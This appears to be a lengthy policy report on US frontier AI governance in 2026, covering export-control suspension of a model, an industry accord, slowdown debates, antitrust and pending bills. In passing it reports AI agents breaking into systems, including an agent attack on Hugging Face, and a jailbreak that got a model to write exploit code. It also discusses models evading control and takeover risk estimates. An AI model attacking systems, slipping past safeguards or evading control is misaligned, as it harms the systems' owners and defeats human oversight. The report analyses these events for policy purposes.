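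The framework the order called for was ready in early August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to it at a White House meeting, but the administration did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reconstructed some of the terms from people familiar with the process and press reports. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though one source said it defined neither phrase clearly. Companies submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review, the developer's employees may have only limited access to the model. That would restrict internal use, which most earlier proposals did not address.

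The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese models that most worry US officials. Smaller American developers of open models complained that customers might prefer products the government had reviewed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only the companies know what is in it.

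### The eighteen-day suspension of Claude Fable 5

By then the government had already taken a frontier model off the market without using the June order. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations doing defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the government directed Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for all customers.

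Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that he wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the 2018 export control act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce tell an individual company that it needs a licence for particular exports.

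Officials call such a notice an "is informed" letter. Lawfare explains that it takes effect at once, without the public consultation a new regulation needs. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the Anthropic case the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

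Lawyers disputed whether the statute reaches that far. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But a customer who asks Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the model. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the letter restricted the models themselves without naming any controlled information that their answers might contain, and Commerce has previously said that potential access to technology does not by itself count as releasing it. According to Lawfare, the legal theory was at least plausible on its face, unlike the government's attempt earlier in the year to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, so no court had to settle the question.

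The technical evidence for the order was also thin, according to Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with weaker models, many could find the same flaws and all could produce the same exploit. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government has not published its own assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, was asked in Congress about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House before the letter went out. He would not confirm or deny it, but said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks, according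 to S&P Global.

Commerce lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June it withdrew the remaining controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised to give the government more access to future models before release, warn it promptly of serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government research. The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

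The June order did not prevent any of this, because its ban on mandatory licensing applies only to its own section on frontier models. Ten days after Trump signed it, Commerce used a different law to impose a licence. Thierer's doubts about the word "voluntary" seem better justified after June, since any developer that refuses a government request now knows Commerce may send a letter.

The episode also showed that the government could take a model off the market, a version of the power Amodei had asked for. But officials acted over foreign access, gave the public no reasons, and had no set procedure for the company to respond. Such an order would not meet the conditions he set in November for a government power to block models.

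### The White House Accord

After the summer's break-ins by AI agents, Trump turned to promises from companies, as Biden had. On 29 September, he and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Trump ordered agencies the same day to use the term wherever the law allows, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

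The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four steps:

1. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
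2. It will give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and fixing any problems.
3. It will work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work.
4. It will appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee this work and receive the reports.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that it has no legal force, sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance and names no auditors. The signatories have yet to agree on standards for the audits, but they accepted that it may one day "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

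On 3 December, administration officials met the companies, with SpaceX representing xAI, and set target dates. CNA (2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls should follow by 31 January 2027, so a company could hire its auditor before anyone has agreed what the auditor should measure. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same day to review compliance.

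On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, or until about 1 February 2027 if the count starts with the announcement. Under its charter, it must review how the government learns of hacks and other AI incidents, and suggest improvements under existing powers. Officials said the force would leave the main responsibility for managing risk to industry, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

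The Commerce Department's standards agency also has a centre for testing AI models. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute and signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test their models before release. Trump's officials renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth that of Britain's AISI, according to WSOC-TV (2026).

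Kessler named the centre as the place where Commerce assesses frontier models, and its staff tested Fable 5's safeguards in June. But the June order leaves the NSA to decide which models to cover, and the Accord gives the centre no role. If the companies' auditors reach conflicting conclusions, no public body is responsible for deciding between them.

### The 2023 and 2026 promises compared

The 2023 commitments and the Accord have a common purpose, but the commitments mostly cover what a company does and publishes when it releases a model, while the Accord mostly covers how a company supervises itself.

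| Subject | Commitments of July 2023 | Accord of September 2026 | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Internal and external tests before release | Monitoring during training and deployment | 2023: readers of what the company publishes; 2026: its auditor and board |
| Models entering other systems | No specific promise | Controls to prevent it | The auditor, and victims who notice |
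| Outside scrutiny | Outside testers; rewards for reporting flaws | An external auditor or evaluator | Anyone can see a reward scheme; the company and its auditor know the findings |
| Supervision inside the company | No specific promise | Internal team and board committee | The board |
| Theft of model weights | Security against hackers and disloyal staff | No specific promise | Hardly anyone outside |
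| Public reporting | Abilities and limits of each major model | No specific promise | Anyone |
| Sharing information | With governments and other companies | Regular meetings of companies to set standards | The participants |
| Labelling of AI content | Marks for sound and images | No specific promise | Anyone with the right software |
| Research and public benefit | Research on social risks; AI for major problems | No specific promise | Readers of the research |
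| Deadlines | None | None in the text; dates added on 3 December | Anyone, if the companies disclose what they did |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | – |

Outsiders can check more of the 2023 promises than of the Accord. Wang and colleagues could score the companies because several of the 2023 promises were to publish something. The Accord will mainly produce audit reports for a board committee, and none of its four steps requires showing them to the public or the government. The Accord does cover training as well as release, whereas the 2023 promise of tests before release did not clearly cover the stage at which the summer's break-ins happened.

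The external auditor is the strongest addition, but the company chooses the auditor. Mondaq compares the arrangement to the independent audits of banks and listed companies. But financial auditors answer to a regulator and check accounts against standards their clients did not write. Under the Accord, an auditor checks that a company's controls are "operating as intended". For now the company decides what its controls are supposed to do, so it could pass with weak controls that work as designed.

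Neither text sets a penalty for a breach, but a company that breaks a public promise can still face legal action. The law that created the FTC forbids deceptive business practices, so a company that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned would risk prosecution. Google, Meta, Nvidia and now Anthropic also have public shareholders, who can sue over false statements. Both kinds of case are easier to win when the promise is precise. A prosecutor can prove that a company hired no auditor by 31 December much more easily than that its controls were not "robust", the Accord's word.

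An official confirmed on 30 September that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which is to rely on the same companies to manage the risks.

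## The reasons governments gave for refusing a slowdown

Biden and Trump both obtained promises from AI companies, but neither the presidents nor the British government asked the companies to develop frontier models more slowly. Officials grew blunter about their reasons for refusing a slowdown between 2023 and 2026.

### What officials said

The Biden White House never formally answered the pause letter of March 2023. When reporters asked about warnings of catastrophe at the end of that month, the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, spoke of a "comprehensive process" to give the federal government a consistent approach to AI. On 4 April Biden said that companies had a responsibility to make their products safe before releasing them, but he did not address the request for a pause. Asked whether AI was dangerous, he replied, "It remains to be seen. It could be." British ministers told Parliament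 that the letter was not aimed at Britain. In October 2023 Sunak argued against rushing to regulate something nobody fully understood.

Vice President JD Vance was the first senior American official to attack the premise behind calls for a slowdown. At the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, he said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also advised governments to be suspicious when large, established companies asked for safety rules.

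Trump responded to Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 the next day, while taking questions at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He accepted that guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 14 September he called the companies' concerns "a hoax" in a phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He posted that day that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

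Vance was milder, saying that the administration was "concerned" and wanted to "regulate smartly", but that companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). David Sacks, who by then was no longer White House AI adviser, told the companies to hold back any model that scared them and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", Garekar reports.

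The White House does not appear to have replied directly to the 30 November essays. Its statement on the 3 December meeting dealt with deadlines under the Accord. It also repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

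### China would overtake

Trump said in Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins." The underlying argument is that the United States can restrain only companies within its reach. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, China may be first to build AI that gives its owner a lasting military and economic advantage, and the United States could not undo the mistake. Sacks used the same argument against a body that would test models before release. He said in August that models would wait in a queue for approval and that "China's gonna win if we do this" (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects his remarks).

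Amodei accepts much of this. He opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposes instead that American companies slow down within a lead over China that export controls protect. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and Chinese companies are short of them. If export controls maintain that shortage, Chinese developers will progress more slowly, and American companies can use part of their lead to work on safety without losing first place. In a post on what the world might look like in 2028, Anthropic argues that a protected lead would also make safety talks with China more likely to succeed. It could also make them less likely to succeed. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which read Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's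 AI development and preserve American "monopolistic hegemony".

Whether the plan works depends on the size of the American lead. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) puts the gap at four to eight months. The research group Epoch finds an average of about seven months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, but Epoch measures from public release dates. ChinaTalk adds two months because American companies often hold back their best models for months.

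Those figures describe a China that learns from American models. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. ChinaTalk sets out an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much this helps. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. On past trends, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation wins back about 6.5 months, which leaves

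13 − 6.5 = 6.5 months,

close to the gap that Epoch measured. The evidence on distillation is thin, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. But if the estimate is roughly right, an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. The AI Futures Project reasons in the same way that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely.

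A wait of 60 to 90 days fits within all these estimates. The extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September is harder to fit. American companies would still make progress under pacing, though, so they would use up the lead more slowly than in a halt. Suppose the lead is L months of progress at today's speed, and that American and Chinese developers now move at fractions a and c of that speed. China draws level after

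L ÷ (c − a) months.

If American companies had a seven-month lead and slowed to half speed while China continued at full speed, China would catch up in 14 months. If China slowed to three-quarters speed because it had less to copy, it would catch up in 28 months. These speeds are only illustrative, but they show that Amodei's plan also depends on how much China slows down.

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If companies only held finished models back for longer safety tests, the real gap might not shrink at all. The argument could weaken because Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If the defence holds, China will fall further behind, but an American slowdown would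 slow China less. ChinaTalk doubts that it will hold for programming, because customers can still see the actions a model takes when it edits and runs their code. Programming is also where Chinese models are closest to American ones, and it is the skill most useful for recursive self-improvement.

A lead over China is also worth less if China can steal the models behind it. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies cannot yet protect their models against a determined state, so if they race ahead, China could obtain the results soon afterward. Companies that slowed down while they improved their security might end up with a larger lead.

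Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but questions what winning means. He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would have to be and how long it would have to last. A small advantage in models does not obviously outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, it is not clear why the United States would still control it. Trump's slogan leaves out the possibility of losing control, which is the danger Amodei wants time to address.

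### The risk is unproven

Sacks gave a careful version of this reason in May 2025, while he still held office. He called loss of control and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about", but thought companies were hyping them to a level for which there was "simply no evidence". No AI system has caused a catastrophe. The people who predict one often sell the technology, and a slowdown would delay real benefits because of a forecast.

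Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He bases his argument on how the agents behaved, which is well documented, rather than on how much they could do. He worries that more skilful agents with the same faults could soon take over the internet, but this forecast is a personal judgement.

The evidence for recursive self-improvement is similarly mixed. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but consider it less clear how much that automation would speed up improvements in AI's capabilities.

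The AI Futures Project argues that waiting for proof is a poor policy if the first failure is irreversible, because no regulator could learn from it. But a regulator that acts before an accident must rely on estimates nobody can check against experience. "For the sake of example", the group puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development proceeds at full speed and around 40% under its preferred rules. Its members disagree about whether an aggressive slowdown today would be clearly good or roughly neutral.

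Trump instead questioned the companies' motives. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and concluded that the concern was a hoax. Sacks suggested a more ordinary motive, telling the companies that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. His explanation makes sense only if such an attack is a real possibility. The administration had also taken Claude Fable 5 off the market in June over a cyber risk, so its officials evidently believe that AI can help people do serious harm. But Trump rejects the idea that AI systems could escape human control, and told Huang that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world."

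### Companies can slow down by themselves

On 13 September Sacks said that he would support any company that held back a dangerous model. This is the hardest reason for the companies to answer, because they are free to train more slowly. Altman partly agreed, writing that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law "to begin the work". On 16 September TechRadar's opinion piece *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* objected that no company had named a model it would delay, though Anthropic has since postponed one.

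The companies reply that they are caught in what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies may both prefer to slow down together. But a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rival, and dangerous AI arrives almost as soon. If its rival slows down, it can gain a lead by continuing. Each therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, and they end up with an outcome neither wanted. Anthropic's delay did not bind Google, which released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports.

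The usual way out of such a dilemma is an agreement, but competition law is an obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that slows down alone does not break this rule, because it makes no agreement. But courts treat some agreements between competitors, including those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal even without proof that they harmed customers. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to cap training or release models later, they would be limiting what they produce and how quickly they improve it.

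A court might instead weigh the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. Safety would still be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court held that a defendant could not justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies would be making a very similar argument. Companies can also be sued for agreeing to delay a technology. In 1969 American carmakers settled a federal case accusing them of conspiring to hold back pollution-control devices. Executives who break the Sherman Act can go to prison for up to ten years, and injured customers can claim three times their losses.

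Even preliminary talks carry risk, since prosecutors can use an exchange of plans between rivals as evidence of an agreement. Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, 2026). Anthropic had already raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause before the summer's attacks, and Felstead warned in June that competition law might prevent it (*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026).

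A waiver could take several forms. The Justice Department can announce that it does not intend to prosecute, but that would not stop a customer or a state from suing. Congress can grant a full exemption. A section of the Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. None of these would protect the companies in Europe, where the EU treaties expressly prohibit agreements that limit "technical development".

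Sacks no longer held office, so he could not formally refuse a waiver. He rejected the need for one, arguing that each company could act alone and that the companies' motives were not "purely altruistic". He also saw the plan as regulatory capture. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* likewise argued that a coordinated slowdown would protect the largest companies from newer rivals. Acting alone works for a company that only wants to keep its own models safe, but not for one that fears what its competitors will build.

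*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how developers might stop work when a model fails safety tests, describes four arrangements. In the first, each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause together. In the third, developers share a single auditor, and all of them pause if any participant's model fails its tests. In the fourth, the law requires tests and pauses. The first raises the least legal difficulty but leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place. The second and third address the dilemma but raise antitrust problems. The fourth avoids both problems, because companies that obey the same statute have not conspired. Amodei drew that conclusion in September, when he called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method of pacing.

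### Existing law is enough

In 2023 the British government relied on its existing regulators. Trump's allies argue that a new law would mostly add delay. They say that companies already have reason to be careful because they could face ruinous lawsuits if they enable a disaster, and that the president can step in if they are careless, as the Fable 5 case showed.

Liability works only after the damage, and only if a victim sues. A reader of the AI Futures Project noted that Hugging Face, the main victim of July's attack, has since agreed to a takeover by Nvidia, which makes a lawsuit against OpenAI look unlikely. No company could pay for the worst outcomes that Amodei describes. Presidential power is the stronger part of the case, and some advocates of a slowdown agree with it. The AI Futures Project claimed in August that the government "could already require" companies to pace frontier development,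 with little setup time. It described four ways to do so:

1. A temporary pause. Companies would have to spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers, so none would be left for training.
2. Quotas for computing power. At least 70% might go to serving customers and 25% to safety research whose results the company publishes. That would leave 5% for making models more capable.
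3. A limit on automated research. Companies could use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A ceiling on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the company would have to keep it below a set level.

The group says much more about how these rules would work than about which law would authorise them. It mentions the Defense Production Act once, as a possible way to control the supply of computing power, and concedes that some proposals may need approval from Congress.

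A reader of the piece set out the objection in detail in a comment. Agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, and no statute mentions training runs or quotas for computing power. The reader thought the government would have to stretch the meaning of one of two laws. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict transactions during a national emergency, but the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) that it does not authorise tariffs. The Act also requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, and an American company training a model in Texas does not fit that description well. The Defense Production Act lets a president allocate materials and facilities for national defence. Presidents have used that power to increase military production, and a court might not uphold an order for data centres to produce less.

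The reader also expected an ordinary regulation to take 12 to 24 months, after which a single judge could block it. If Congress had to pass a statute first, the process could take four to six years. The AI Futures Project's members expect AI to fully automate software engineering between 2027 and 2030, so such a rule could arrive too late. Other readers replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, and that the administration had already given AI companies orders without any law on frontier models.

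The Fable 5 case partly supports those readers, because Commerce needed only a letter to impose export controls on Anthropic. The former White House official Chris McGuire explains in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that Biden's officials had generally exempted emerging technologies from controls on foreigners inside the United States, because they worried about the effect on American business. Trump's officials applied such controls to Anthropic anyway. But export law governs who receives a technology, so the June letter would not have stopped Anthropic's American employees from training the next model. A similar letter could disrupt a company with many foreign researchers, but it would be a crude way to set the pace of development and would be open to challenge.

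The government can interrupt a release within hours, but its power to slow training is untested. Garekar's description of the June order as a "kill switch" applies only to interrupting releases. Amodei's proposed statute would give the government the power to slow training.

### Nobody could verify or enforce it

Enforcement is a serious problem for any slowdown, though Trump, Vance and Sacks gave it little weight in September. A company could claim to have stopped training and continue in secret. It could stockpile training data for the day the rule ended, or pay an outside firm to generate data with the company's models and then buy the data back. Its engineers could keep making models more efficient without any large training runs. Much safety research also improves a model's abilities, so a regulator might not be able to tell permitted work from forbidden work.

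The AI Futures Project answers most of these points for the domestic case. Outside auditors with employee-level access would check how a company uses its computing power. The company would agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, and whistleblowers could report breaches. The requirement to publish safety research is meant to remove the temptation to disguise other work as safety, since competitors would get the benefit for free. The group admits that its fourth option, the ceiling on risk, is much harder to apply. It suggests about 1% a month for each company. If three companies each ran that risk independently for 17 months, the chance of at least one disaster would be

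1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 40%.

Quotas for computing power are harder to abuse than limits based on estimated risk, because auditors can count chips but cannot measure a 1% chance of an AI takeover. Companies have a strong incentive to argue for a lower risk estimate, and a hostile government could use the estimate to punish a company it disliked.

Auditors also need a legal right to keep their access to AI companies. Readers of the proposal pointed out that evaluators now enter by invitation, and that a company could withdraw access when an audit threatened to stop its training. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right of entry. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are also there by invitation, which is one reason Amodei wants a law requiring such evaluators.

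Verification between states is harder. A government might hide data centres from inspectors or tamper with monitoring equipment, which a company would struggle to do under American law. The AI Futures Project thinks that if countries agreed to a slowdown without preparation, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips to convince the other. Engineers could avoid this by modifying data centres in advance so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its talks with Beijing to start developing such measures before either side has decided whether it wants a slowdown.

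## Why industry support has not produced a federal law in the United States

AI executives have asked Congress for rules since May 2023, and members of both parties have responded with frameworks, drafts and bills. None had become law by early December 2026.

### From Altman's licence to Schumer's roadmap

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI models above a set level of capability. The agency could withdraw a licence from a company that broke its safety standards, and independent auditors would check compliance. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators for regulation. But the companies disagreed about how to regulate AI. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

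The subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, turned the idea into a short framework that September. Under the framework, developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4 would need a licence from an independent body, and people harmed by AI could sue. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed the framework at a hearing a few days later. The senators did not turn the whole framework into a bill. Two years later they introduced a bill that would put advanced models through an Energy Department testing programme before release, but it has not become law.

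Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, held nine forums on AI between September and December 2023, all closed to the public. At the first, he asked guests including Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. The question was so broad that executives who disagreed about licensing could give the same answer. In May 2024, Schumer and three other senators published a "roadmap" that recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research. They did not propose a licensing agency, and they left committees to write any legislation. In July, the Senate Commerce Committee approved a modest bill to establish the government's AI Safety Institute in law while keeping its tests voluntary. The full Senate never voted on it.

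Republicans won the Senate in November 2024, and Ted Cruz of Texas became chair of the Commerce Committee. When Sam Altman of OpenAI testified before the committee on 8 May 2025, Cruz asked what would happen if the United States copied Europe and required prior government approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous". The licence he had proposed two years earlier was a form of prior approval, so senators who still favoured licensing could no longer count on OpenAI's support.

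OpenAI moved back towards supporting binding rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 9 September 2026, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the company emailed congressional offices the same day, urging them to "act now".

### The FRONTIER Act

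By then the House had a detailed bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its duties grow with the size of the company, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

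| Developer | Revenue and AI spending, measured over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government, and undergo an annual independent audit |
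| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Also retain a government-licensed organisation to assess the company's safety continuously |

An earlier draft applied its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The new test also covers young companies that spend heavily but have little revenue.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The licensed organisation would judge whether the company had reduced this risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it.

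If that organisation found a catastrophic risk to be imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. A company that defied a final order for its full term could owe

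90 × $10 million = $900 million

for one violation, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

This comes close to the blocking power that Amodei requested in November, and it includes the stated reasons and right of reply that Commerce did not provide when it suspended Claude Fable 5. But it would not control the pace of development, because the secretary could act only in an emergency. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack, since loss of control counts as a critical safety incident. It is less clear whether Commerce could have suspended the model, because the attack did little damage but the legal test concerns the harm that officials can foresee.

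According to Trahan's summary, the bill would let officials raise the compute threshold by regulation. The summary mentions no power to lower it, so the bill could miss dangerous models that need less computing power.

Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the draft, like the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to test models, publish safety plans and report incidents. But under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would act first and the court would review the order afterwards.

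### The Senate talks and the rival plans

In the Senate, Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, negotiated with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz and Klobuchar had already written an AI-related law on an easier subject. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. People close to the new talks told Semafor on 10 September that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned of human extinction, had motivated the senators. These people expected a bill as early as the following week.

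The senators discussed a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. Under it, the commerce secretary could demand proof of those precautions and send government auditors to test products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported that negotiators also wanted to let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court, and to stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. Cruz described the target as biological and nuclear threats, while Klobuchar spoke more broadly of having government experts test models "to make sure AI is safe".

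*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on 11 September that negotiators disagreed about how far to go. Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress in January.

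Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published a second House plan, an outline of a SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The three were still seeking advice on the text.

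Other members of Congress want to go much further. The Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence would also pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, until a federal review process is running. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to accelerate AI research, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Companies already use their models for that, so the ban's reach would depend on whether a system must also meet the other criteria.

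Licensing proposals have also returned, in a form no company has requested. Democratic Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would require every AI company to hold a public charter, renewable every ten years. Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

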